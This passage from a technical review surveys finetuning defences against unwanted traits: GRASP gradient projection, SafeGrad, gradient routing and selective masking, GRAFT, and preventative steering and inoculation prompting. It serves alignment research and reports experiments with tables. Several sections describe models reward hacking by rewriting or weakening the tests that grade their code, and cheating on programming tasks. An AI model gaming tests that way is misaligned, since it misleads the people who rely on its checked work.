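As with removal, AdamW's rescaling can put back part of what the projection took out of the gradient. In the example above, the edited gradient has rows (−0.6, 0.8) and (3, 1). Adam's first step keeps roughly only the signs of these entries, giving (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The component along uvᵀ was zero in the edited gradient but is −0.2 after this rescaling. Without the projection, it would have been 1.4.

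LoRA can cause a second leak, even under plain gradient descent. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) shows that training an adapter with its reading matrix A fixed amounts to full finetuning with the gradient multiplied by AᵀA, up to a constant. If the adapter reads only the first input number, the first row of the edited gradient becomes (−0.6, 0), and the component along uvᵀ is −0.48. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues define their projection for the full matrix and do not explain how they apply it to LoRA's two factors, so it is unclear how much this leak affects their runs.

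Their check on the finished model covers both leaks. For each of the 196 matrices in the medical model, they computed the share of the update that lies along the blocked pair:

ρ = |uᵀΔWv| / ‖ΔW‖

ρ averaged 0.718 after undefended finetuning and 0.015 after GRASP, where it never exceeded 0.061. The reported mean reduction was 49-fold and the median was 93-fold. A random update to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix would typically have a ρ of about 0.001, so some of the pattern evidently returned, but too little to undermine the method. Chen, Hao and colleagues found somewhat larger leaks in their refusal experiment. Neither measurement can detect a trait that the model learned along a different pair.

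### GRASP against undefended finetuning

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three datasets. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct for the insecure code and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for the other two.

| Training data | Unwanted effect, undefended | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, undefended | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 59.1% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
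| Bad medical advice | 2.5% misaligned | 0.6% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | +0.137 political drift | +0.061 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 |

The task score for insecure code is the share of 1,000 held-out prompts that the model completed with vulnerable code. The original model scored 39.9%, so GRASP kept 97% of the gain from undefended finetuning. But it needed three epochs to do so, compared with about two for the undefended model. After two epochs, GRASP's task score was 86.2%, which means it had kept 86% of the gain.

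The figure of 59.1% exaggerates how malicious the undefended model was. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions and counted misaligned answers in two ways. The first count, which gave the 59.1%, includes every answer with an alignment score below 30. The second also requires a coherence score of at least 50, and by this count only 4.0% of the undefended model's answers were misaligned. At least 55 of the 59.1 percentage points must come from answers that the judge considered incoherent. Many of these may have been code, since the first count did not filter out code and the model had just trained on 6,000 coding examples. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call the first count the Betley protocol, but according to Nadaf, the protocol of Betley and colleagues includes the coherence requirement.

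GRASP reduced both measures to zero. The drop that reflects malice is from 4.0% to zero, or from at most 32 answers in 800 to none. The larger drop shows that GRASP also prevented most of the incoherent answers, which is useful but different from preventing a malicious persona.

The two counts nearly agree for medical advice. GRASP reduced misalignment from 2.5% in the undefended model to 0.6% by the first count, and from 2.7% to 0.5% by the second. This is a fall from about 20 answers in 800 to about 5. GPT-4o also scored how well each model gave the subtly wrong advice that the dataset teaches, using held-out medical prompts. This task score stayed the same, so GRASP seems to have confined the bad advice to medicine, though the score counts only answers that engaged with the question.

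The political experiment used 3,407 documents from financial forums on Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The model continued prompts about healthcare, immigration, gun control and other subjects outside finance. GPT-4o scored each continuation 1 if it leaned right, 0 if it leaned left and 0.5 if it was neutral or mixed. The average score was 0.336 before finetuning, 0.473 after finetuning with no defense and 0.397 after finetuning with GRASP.

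GRASP's financial answers also scored higher than the undefended model's, at 0.99 against 0.77, but lower than the original model's 1.69. Finetuning on this corpus made the answers worse, and GRASP prevented only part of the damage. A run that learned less from the corpus would also show less political drift and better financial content. This objection is weaker for insecure code, where the model did learn the task.

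Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report no error bars. In their only other runs that edit the weight gradient, they block a direction found from labelled answers, which is also meant to represent the trait. They therefore have no control that blocks something unrelated. A random pair would be a poor control because the gradient has almost no component along it. Blocking the second-largest pair, or the largest pair from a run on harmless data, would better show how much depends on finding the right pair.

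### Removing the correlation and keeping the concept

Their argument for editing weight gradients is based on what causes the harm. A model may need the concept of a malicious programmer, for example to recognise an attack or review code for hidden flaws. The harm arises when finetuning ties that persona to ordinary requests, so a good intervention should prevent the new association and leave the concept intact. GRASP doesn't change the forward pass and starts from the original weights, so it deletes nothing outright.

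The experiments support the first half of this claim better than the second. Misalignment fell, and the models retained most of what finetuning had taught them about the task. But no experiment tested whether the models could still use the concept, by portraying a malicious character on request or spotting malicious intent in someone else's code. Comparisons with activation ablation cannot settle this either, because the two methods differ in where they make the edit as well as in what the edit is meant to preserve.

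Nadaf did run such a test on a related method. He collected the directions along which the weight changes in three already misaligned models write, reduced them to eight shared directions, and blocked a new finetuning run from writing along those eight in the middle half of the layers. He measured misalignment as the log probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. Blocking the shared directions lowered this difference by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for eight random directions, but it lowered the judged misalignment rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

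The constraint also reduced a similar margin, for portraying a capable bad author on request, from 9.31 to 3.50, while the margin under the random constraint was 9.56. Part of this drop may come from preventing finetuning from strengthening the ability, since a constraint on updates cannot erase what the original weights contain. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that editing the weight update will leave the concept intact.

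GRASP differs from Nadaf's constraint in ways that could explain its better results. It finds a separate pair for each matrix, covers every layer, and takes its pairs from a first run on the same data. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

The causal language also overstates what the algorithm can do. In the insecure-code data, the task and the persona always occur together, so the data alone cannot determine which one a weight change supports. GRASP separates them by the size of the weight change, so the causal interpretation holds only if the largest change is the unwanted association.

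### When the dominant direction is the task

The algorithm does not distinguish a trait from a task. If finetuning teaches one simple, consistent behaviour, such as always replying in a certain format, the task may be the largest pattern. GRASP would then block the task instead of the unwanted trait. The same could happen when the developer wants a consistent persona, such as a patient customer-service agent, and the unwanted trait affects only some of the examples.

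*ReGRA* (2026) takes the reading and writing directions of a first finetuning run and subtracts the part of each later gradient G that lies in both. This leaves G − P_U G P_V, where P_U and P_V project onto the writing and reading directions. With one pair of directions, this is GRASP's formula. Unlike GRASP, *ReGRA* assumes the removed directions are useful, and removes them so that a second adapter complements the first instead of repeating what it learned.

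Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that in their insecure-code experiment the top pairs could not have encoded the task, because blocking them left the task score at 92.3%. This is reasonable evidence, though the model may have relearned the task along other pairs during the third epoch. For the other datasets, they cite the gap after the first singular value. On average, the top pair accounted for 60.2% of the squared size of the medical update and 63.4% of the political one, and the later singular values declined smoothly.

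A large gap shows that one pattern dominates, but not which one. The gap also needs a baseline for comparison, because raw figures can mislead. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that, by one common count, a finetuning update used 97% of the available directions and pure noise used 99.6%, so a high count is little evidence that finetuning spread the change widely. Noise is unlikely to explain a top pair that holds 60% of a LoRA update, but ordinary finetuning on harmless data might also produce such a pair.

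A more direct check would be to add only the top pairs from the first run to the original model. If the resulting model is malicious on general questions and no better at the task, GRASP has found the trait. If it performs the task and behaves normally otherwise, blocking those pairs would be a mistake. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* suggests the result would be a mixture of the two, since strengthening only the two medical adapters still produced mostly non-medical misalignment. The check also requires some idea of what the unwanted behaviour looks like, which makes an unsupervised method less appealing.

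### Directions defined by a second objective

In gradient surgery, the developer writes down a second objective, such as continuing to refuse harmful requests, and computes its gradient alongside the main task's, so they don't have to guess which direction is unwanted. The idea comes from research on training one network for several tasks. Orthogonal gradient descent, designed for tasks learned one after another, projects each new gradient away from stored gradients of earlier tasks. PCGrad, designed for tasks learned together, projects one task's gradient away from another's only when the two conflict.

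Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, apply this to companies that finetune models on data supplied by customers. A few harmful examples in the data can undo the model's safety training. The company is assumed to have a small trusted set of harmful requests, with a safe response to each. At every step, SafeGrad computes the gradient g of the customer's task and the gradient a of a safety loss on the trusted set. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps one objective hurts the other, and SafeGrad changes the task gradient to

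g′ = g − (g · a / ‖a‖²) a

If there is no conflict, g′ = g. The final gradient is g′ + ρa, where the weight ρ is normally 1. For example, if g = (3, −1) and a = (0, 2), the dot product is −2 and g′ = (3, 0). The final gradient is then (3, 2), whereas adding g and a directly would give (3, 1).

When the gradients conflict, the final gradient is g + (ρ + |g · a|/‖a‖²) a. The projection is therefore equivalent to giving the safety gradient just enough extra weight to cancel the conflict. Under plain gradient descent, it also guarantees that a small enough step cannot increase the safety loss on the current batch of trusted examples. But SafeGrad uses AdamW, whose rescaling weakens this guarantee too.

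The safety loss uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions on the trusted examples have moved from the original model's. The loss and its gradient are both zero at the start, so there is no safety direction until finetuning changes the model's predictions on those examples. The direction then changes as training proceeds, whereas GRASP fixes its pairs before the second run begins.

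In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues finetuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples. Most taught the model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and the rest were harmful requests with harmful answers. The trusted set had 100 examples. A separate safety model checked answers to 1,000 harmful requests, and the table gives the percentage it flagged as unsafe.

| Harmful share of the data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
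|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended finetuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Average accuracy on the sentiment task was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% without it. The safety results were similar for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and for datasets of news topics and school mathematics. SafeGrad required almost four times as much computation, measured as memory multiplied by time.

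It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the projection. When 20% of the data was harmful, SafeGrad left 4.4% of answers unsafe with the KL loss and 11.7% with an ordinary loss on the safe responses. Mixing safety examples into the data left 32.7% unsafe, but SafeGrad also takes a separate batch of safety examples at every step, which gives them much more influence. Yi and colleagues report no run that uses the KL loss without the projection, which would be needed to isolate the projection's effect.

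SafeGrad also protects only what the trusted examples cover. Its tests involve openly harmful requests. Finetuning on insecure code or subtly bad advice might change the model's character without conflicting much with the gradient for refusing those requests. GRASP was designed for traits that nobody thought to write examples for.

### Newer forms of gradient surgery

Yi and colleagues found that the two gradients conflicted more as the harmful share of the data rose, with their average cosine falling from 0.02 on harmless data to −0.16 on entirely harmful data. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports conflict even on harmless mathematics and code. The two papers used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. If ordinary tasks often conflict with safety, surgery could protect models from accidental damage as well as from malicious customers, but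 it would also remove part of what models learn from harmless data.

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) uses the same two gradients but changes how they interact. It measures their cosine every 20 steps and raises the weight of the safety loss when they conflict. This is similar to SafeGrad, whose projection also amounts to extra weight on the safety gradient, but SafeGrad recalculates the weight at every step, while this method adjusts it gradually.

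*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead projects the gradient of safety training away from directions that matter for general abilities, so that making a model safer does less damage to its usefulness. *NeuronGuard* (2026) chooses at random which of two conflicting gradients to project, to avoid favouring either objective. This random choice loses SafeGrad's guarantee, because when it projects the safety gradient, a strong enough task gradient can still increase the safety loss.

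## Sending gradients to chosen parts of the network

Removal, sign-forcing and GRASP all try to stop a model from learning something. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed in *Gradient Routing* (2024), lets the model learn it but confines the learning to a part of the network that the developer can later delete. It requires labels on some of the training data instead of a trait direction.

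The method can work even when the labels are incomplete. In several experiments, deleting the chosen part of the network also removed much of what the model had learned from similar, unlabelled examples. Most of this evidence comes from small models trained from scratch, but a 2026 paper applies the method to pretrained language models, in both supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning.

### Masks in the backward pass

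Backpropagation finds the gradient at a point v in the network by adding up what comes back from every point u that v feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each of these contributions by a weight α, which can differ for every training example i:

gᵢ(v) = Σᵤ αᵢ(v, u) gᵢ(u) ∂u/∂v

Here gᵢ(v) is the routed gradient at v, and the calculation starts from a value of 1 at the loss. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting an α to 0 blocks that path for that example. The α values don't affect the forward pass.

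Cloud and colleagues implement this with a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass. With a mask m between 0 and 1, they replace each activation h with

h′ = m h + (1 − m) stop(h)

The two terms always add up to h, so the model's predictions stay the same, but only a fraction m of the gradient passes through.

For example, suppose a network's output is the sum of two hidden numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the developer plans to keep h₁ and delete h₂. Each hidden number is a weighted sum of two inputs, and all weights start at zero. An ordinary example has input (1, 0), a flagged example has input (0, 1), and the correct output is 1 for both. The loss is half the squared error, so each example gives a gradient of −1 at both hidden numbers. Routing applies the mask (1, 0) to the ordinary example and (0, 1) to the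 flagged one. The table shows the result of one step on both examples with learning rate 0.5.

| | Weights into h₁ | Weights into h₂ | Outputs (ordinary, flagged) | Outputs after deleting h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Gradient routing | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

After routing, deleting h₂ removes everything the network learned from the flagged example without removing anything it learned from the ordinary one. Routing slows learning, though, because each example updates only half the network.

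### Routing a word and a topic

Cloud and colleagues first routed a single word. They trained a 303-million-parameter model on educational web text, and wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient at every number in the residual stream except the first, in layers 6 to 18. The trained model associated that first number most strongly with "California", followed by variants of the word and then Oregon, Colorado and Texas, which they had not routed. Adding a constant to this number steered the model toward writing about California, so they had in effect chosen the concept's direction before training instead of searching for it afterwards.

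They also tried to remove a topic from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "COVID", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those units after training. The deletion by itself was not selective, because it raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to weapons and by 1.94 on general web text.

The difference appeared only after further training. The researchers finetuned the damaged model on general text for 32 steps, then tested how easily it could relearn the topic by training it on two of the biology texts for 20 steps. At the model's best point during this relearning, its loss was still 0.182 above the original value on biology and 0.032 above it on general text. These increases lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 17% and 3%, respectively. When the researchers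 excluded the 20 routed tokens from the score, the increase on biology was 0.171, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing is better than discarding the labelled data when the labels are incomplete, because of an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled examples builds useful features in the chosen region. Those features also help the model predict similar unlabelled examples, which reduces the error on them, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

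In the tiny network, for example, the output for the flagged input is already 0.5 after the routed step. If the same example then appears without a label, the error is 0.5 instead of 1, so the example changes the permanent weights half as much as it would have at the start. After many routed steps, it would hardly change them at all.

Cloud and colleagues tested this in a 28-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. They tried to make it bad at stories that mention forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing followed by deletion raised the loss on forest stories more than discarding the labelled ones did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When they labelled all the forest stories, discarding them was the most robust to retraining.

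A comparison with a different architecture, in which one module processed only the labelled forest stories and another processed everything else, supports this explanation. Deleting the forest module removed the topic only if every story had a label. Unlabelled stories never passed through the forest module, so its features could not reduce the error on them. For absorption to work, the removable region must be active on the unlabelled data. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* points out that the region must also be big enough to store the knowledge, or the model will store some of it elsewhere.

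### Selective gradient masking

Masking activation gradients, as Cloud and colleagues did, does not stop every weight connected to a masked unit from learning. If the mask blocks the gradient at certain hidden units of a feed-forward network, the matrix that writes from those units to the residual stream still learns, because its weight gradient is the gradient at its output times the units' activations, and the mask changes neither. The mask also blocks part of the gradient to earlier layers, including the parts of those layers that are supposed to learn.

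Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid both problems by running backpropagation as usual and then setting selected weight gradients to zero. They call this selective gradient masking, and it treats the training data in three ways:

- Examples labelled as the unwanted topic update only the removable weights.
- Examples confidently labelled as harmless pass through the network with the removable weights switched off, so that the model learns to work without them.
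- All other examples train the whole network normally.

They measured absorption directly by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish and then trying to remove the Spanish. In one run of their largest model, which had 64 million parameters, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the permanent weights. This leakage stayed at or below about 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though they tested only models with 8 to 64 million parameters.

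Shilov and colleagues also varied how often harmless text was wrongly labelled as Spanish. Selective masking removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did at most error rates, except when the labels caught every Spanish example. The model's English was usually somewhat worse with masking than with filtering.

A second experiment used an existing classifier's labels for Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared selective masking with a weak filter, which discarded only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. They converted each final loss into the reduction in training compute that would give an ordinary model the same loss. Ideally, this reduction is large for biology and small for other subjects.

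| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative figures for general knowledge because the filtered models trained more on everything else in place of the discarded articles. Selective masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter, but its loss of general knowledge was equivalent to training with about 5% less compute. The activation-gradient version lost far more, and its final model was only about as good as the weakly filtered model had been a fifth of the way through training.

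To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues finetuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it was as good at biology as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps after selective masking, 350 after strict filtering and 325 after weak filtering. It took 50 steps for a model that had learned biology normally and then gone through RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a topic. Keeping knowledge out of the permanent weights seems much more durable than suppressing it later, but filtering is about as durable as selective masking.

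These comparisons filter out whole documents, so they may understate how well filtering can cope with noisy labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so document filters throw away good data. According to *DETER* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual tokens still works with noisy labels if the developer uses enough compute for pretraining.

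Unlike filtering, routing can use a single training run to produce both a model with the knowledge and a model without it. The standard version of selective masking does this poorly, because even before deletion its model had learned biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. With looser masking, the model matched an ordinary one trained with 30% less compute before deletion, and still 88% less after deletion. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) route several kinds of dangerous knowledge into separate modules that the developer can switch on or off. AE Studio, where most of the team works, reports that one such model can approximate several separately filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but calls the research preliminary.

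### Routing during finetuning

When routing begins in finetuning, the model already has most of its knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore targets a behaviour, reward hacking, rather than knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score without doing the task, for example by rewriting the test that grades its code.

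The GRAFT method freezes the pretrained weights and adds two small sets of feed-forward units to every layer, one to keep and one to delete. An automatic monitor flags some of the hacks. Flagged answers update only the removable units, with a doubled gradient to make up for the blocked half, while unflagged answers update both sets. Adam's rescaling would cancel the doubling, so GRAFT bases the rescaling on the gradients before routing.

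Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns its solution and the test that checks it. Their monitor recognised only one kind of hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. Penalising the flagged answers eliminated that hack, but the model learned to remove a rule from the test instead, and did so in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the model hacked in 1.6% of answers after the chosen units were deleted, compared with 4.7% before training, and its success rate on honest puzzles rose from 60.2% to 79.2%. Training and deleting the same units without routing gradients left a hack rate of about 22%.

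This result doesn't depend on absorption, since the undetectable hacks never became common during training. Before deletion, the model was already earning its reward with the detectable hack and had little to gain from finding another. In some of the team's six small test environments, undetectable hacks did appear throughout training, and deletion suppressed those too. But the method failed in one environment when the researchers swapped which forms of the hack the monitor could detect, and the final model hacked about 60% of the time.

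Their experiment with supervised finetuning is closer to trait control. They finetuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, but they labelled only a fifth of those and left the rest unlabelled in training. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model finetuned with routing never did. Qwen3-32B cheated about 30% of the time before finetuning, as did a model finetuned only on honest recordings. A model finetuned without routing cheated about 80% of the time.

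A cheating rate of zero is not clearly desirable, since the model was disobeying an instruction. Avoiding the bad examples can't be the only cause, since perfect filtering avoided them too. Without the prompt, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. The model with GRAFT's two sets of units but no routing also stayed below that rate, and it solved more tasks honestly. Ward and colleagues ran each method only once, so the result needs replication.

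It is also unclear how much absorption contributes in finetuning. An unlabelled example can affect the permanent weights less because the error is smaller, as in the tiny network, or because more of the update goes to the removable weights. Shilov and colleagues found evidence of the second effect in an experiment where unlabelled Spanish text changed the removable weights proportionally more than the permanent ones. Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small environments and found no strong separation.

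Ordinary LoRA may make this separation harder. Two adapters on the same matrix add their outputs, y = W₀x + Δ₁x + Δ₂x, so if both are full matrices, every unrouted example gives both adapters exactly the same gradient. The tiny network also has this property. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated behaviours less well than their feed-forward units and suggest this property as the reason. Hidden units that already respond to cheating, by contrast, can receive larger updates from new examples of it.

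### Labels or directions

Routing requires a way to recognise at least some of the unwanted data. Removal and GRASP don't need that data to be labelled, but they do need a direction that represents the trait, found either from contrasting prompts or from a first finetuning run. A trait that involves several directions isn't a problem for routing, because the chosen region can represent the trait with any set of directions.

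However, the labels must separate the unwanted trait from the task. This is possible for the programming recordings, where some sessions are honest and others are not, and for the SafeGrad data, which mixed film reviews with harmful requests. But every example in the insecure-code dataset teaches both vulnerable code and a malicious persona. Routing all 6,000 examples to a removable region and deleting it would mostly undo the finetuning, including the coding task. Routing individual tokens would help only if the persona and the task were learned from different tokens, which seems unlikely when the malice is in the code itself.

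The relearning results from pretraining also do not apply directly to finetuning. When Shilov and colleagues deleted the biology weights, little biology remained elsewhere in the network. A finetuned model still has all its pretrained weights, which may already be able to represent a malicious persona. Deleting an adapter can remove the tendency to adopt that persona, but any such ability would remain, and a later round of finetuning might quickly bring the tendency back. Ward and colleagues do not report testing this.

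## Adding the trait to the activations during training

Removal, sign-forcing and GRASP edit the gradients without changing the forward pass. Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted trait to the model's activations during finetuning, lets backpropagation run as usual, and stops adding the trait when training ends. Inoculation prompting is similar, but it adds an instruction to the input telling the model to exhibit the trait.

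Steering and prompting both protect far better than removing the gradient along the trait direction. In Grant and colleagues' main experiment, steering lowered the evil score from 91.7 to 33.3, and prompting lowered it to 31.6. Stronger settings brought the score close to zero, but they also kept the model from learning a harmless habit from the same data.

### Why adding a trait can prevent it

Preventative steering applies the usual steering formula during training, at every token of a chosen layer:

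h̃ = h + εv

The strength ε and the trait direction v stay fixed while the adapters train.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) compares the method to a vaccine. Finetuning on malicious text normally shifts the model toward malice because that shift improves its predictions. If the vector already supplies the shift, training has less error to correct by changing the weights.

The two-route model from earlier makes this concrete. Steering adds ε to the trait that the model supplies along the watched direction (a) and by the other path (b), so the loss becomes

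L = (1 − ε − a − b)²

With ε = 0, the model learns the whole trait. With ε = 1, the error is zero from the start, so neither a nor b changes, and the model lacks the trait once the vector is removed. With ε = 2, the vector adds too much of the trait, and training compensates by lowering a + b to −1. The final level is 1 − ε wherever the model starts, so training with ε = 1 would also remove the trait from a model that already had it.

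Unlike removal, steering shrinks the error, which weakens the pressure on both paths. In practice the correction is imperfect, because different tokens need different amounts of the trait and a constant vector cannot match them all.

Inoculation prompting relies on the same logic. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, each preceded by the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they tested the model without the instruction, it answered in capitals but in English. Wichers and colleagues (2025), on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, applied the idea to code that cheats on tests. In every training prompt, they included an instruction that encouraged cheating.

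A prompt is easier to use, since it needs no access to the model's activations. But it is harder to control, because there is no obvious way to double the strength of an instruction as a developer can double ε.

### Steering during training or after it

Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering and compared it with steering against the trait after training. They built datasets that induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts) and finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. Some of the data looked fairly innocent. According to Anthropic, one set contained only wrong answers to maths questions, and a model trained on it showed all three traits.

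Subtracting the persona vector while the finetuned model wrote its answers reversed these changes, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during finetuning limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

MMLU measures knowledge a model had before finetuning, so it cannot show whether steering stops the model from learning new facts. The same team tested this in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, with each fact rephrased as 20 short conversations. To the model, a new fact resembles an invented one, so this training can also make it more likely to hallucinate. They then steered with the hallucination vector at every layer, just strongly enough to return the hallucination score to its original level of about 20.

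| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before finetuning | about 6% |
| Undefended finetuning | 93% |
| Preventative steering (strength 1.25) | 79% |
| Steering after training (strength 2.0) | 37% |

Steering after training erased nearly two thirds of what the model had learned and substantially lowered its MMLU score. Preventative steering left the MMLU score intact and reduced the new knowledge by about a sixth, from 93% to 79%. That is much better, but a developer who finetunes a model to teach it facts would notice the loss.

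Developers often won't know whether a dataset will induce a trait, so the follow-up also used steering while training on accurate medical advice and on answers the model had written itself, neither of which induces the traits. MMLU scores barely changed. The evil score stayed at zero, and the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from modest starting levels to about zero, as the toy model predicts when the vector supplies more of a trait than fitting the data requires. These results suggest that steering is fairly safe as a precaution, though MMLU would not detect a failure to learn the medical material.

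### Results on openly evil data

Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three epochs on the "heavy" evil data, the same 4,681 examples they used for removal and sign-forcing. For steering, they added the evil vector to the output of the 20th of the model's 28 blocks, with ε = 2. For inoculation, they put one of three evil prompts, chosen at random for each example, before the user's first message. On a milder dataset, the score rose only to 34.3 without a defense. Steering kept it at 1.3 and inoculation at 2.0.

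The scores on the heavy data, 33.3 and 31.6, are averages over answers that varied widely. Of the steered model's 200 answers, 30% still scored 50 or more for evil, as did 36% of the inoculated model's.

The near tie between the two methods does not mean that they are equally good, because both have a strength setting, and the researchers chose the settings to have a similar effect on a harmless lesson. Raising ε from 1 to 9 lowered the evil score from 63.3 to 2.8. For prompting, the strength depends on how many prompts take turns. A bank of ten left the score at 75.7, while one fixed prompt lowered it to 1.7.

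Earlier work on inoculation used one fixed prompt, which explains why it reported stronger protection. When Grant and colleagues tried nine prompts on sycophantic data, each used alone, the sycophancy score averaged 5.6, compared with 94.1 for undefended finetuning and 41.1 for a three-prompt bank. They suspect that the protection depends on consistency from one training step to the next. However, a low score may only mean that the model has stopped agreeing with false claims. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that the model should also correct them, and reports that inoculated models rarely did so on a test about greatest common divisors.

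Prompting protected better than steering in several other settings, after the researchers had matched the two methods as closely as they could:

| Model and trait | Undefended | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, evil | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, evil | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |

The hallucination result is a problem for steering because the coefficient ε was already large, at 9. The follow-up experiments controlled hallucination with a much smaller coefficient, but they steered at every layer and trained on true facts, whereas the data here taught the model to make things up.

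### Removing a trait the model already has

Steering clearly outperforms the three-prompt bank when the model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues first finetuned the model on the heavy data without any defence, which gave it an evil score of 91.7, and then trained it on the same data again. Compared with a second undefended run, steering lowered the final score by 61.0 and the three-prompt bank lowered it by 0.7.

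Steering removed more of the trait as its strength ε increased, from 8.9 points at ε = 0.5 to 88.4 at ε = 9. The amount removed was always within 2.8 points of the amount that steering at the same strength prevented in a model that had never had the trait. So the final score depended on the strength of the vector and hardly at all on the starting point, as the toy model predicts.

None of the prompt banks, which ranged from one prompt to ten, lowered the evil score by more than 1.6 points. Single prompts did somewhat better on a model that started with a lower evil score, 34.3. They reduced it by an average of 8.7 points across six prompts, but the further training alone accounted for 3.9 of those points. Steering lowered the same model's score to 2.1.

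This is probably because telling an evil model to be evil barely changes its predictions, so the prompt does little to make training increase or reduce the trait. But the vector adds the same amount of the trait however evil the model already is, and training then has to compensate for the excess.

### What else the defences block

To test for side effects, Grant and colleagues converted every answer in the evil data to capital letters. Finetuning on this data taught a model both to be evil and to write in capitals, and a selective defence would stop it from learning only the evil behaviour.

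| Defence | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 99.4% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 97.2% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 50.8% |
| Steering, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 9.0% |
| Ten prompts | 81.4 | 99.5% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 54.8% |
| One prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

(The researchers measured capitals on a separate set of questions, which they used to choose the main settings of ε = 2 and three prompts.)

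Every setting that brought the evil score below 20 also almost completely stopped the model from learning to write in capitals, which has nothing to do with malice. One prompt's near-total protection on the evil data therefore looks less impressive, because the prompt also stopped the model from learning most of the other traits the answers shared.

A prompt can block a model from learning traits the prompt doesn't mention. When Grant and colleagues trained a model with a single prompt that asked only for capital letters, it expressed the evil trait 18% as much as a model trained without a defense. This is hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' result, in which a prompt about Spanish did not stop the model from learning to write in capitals.

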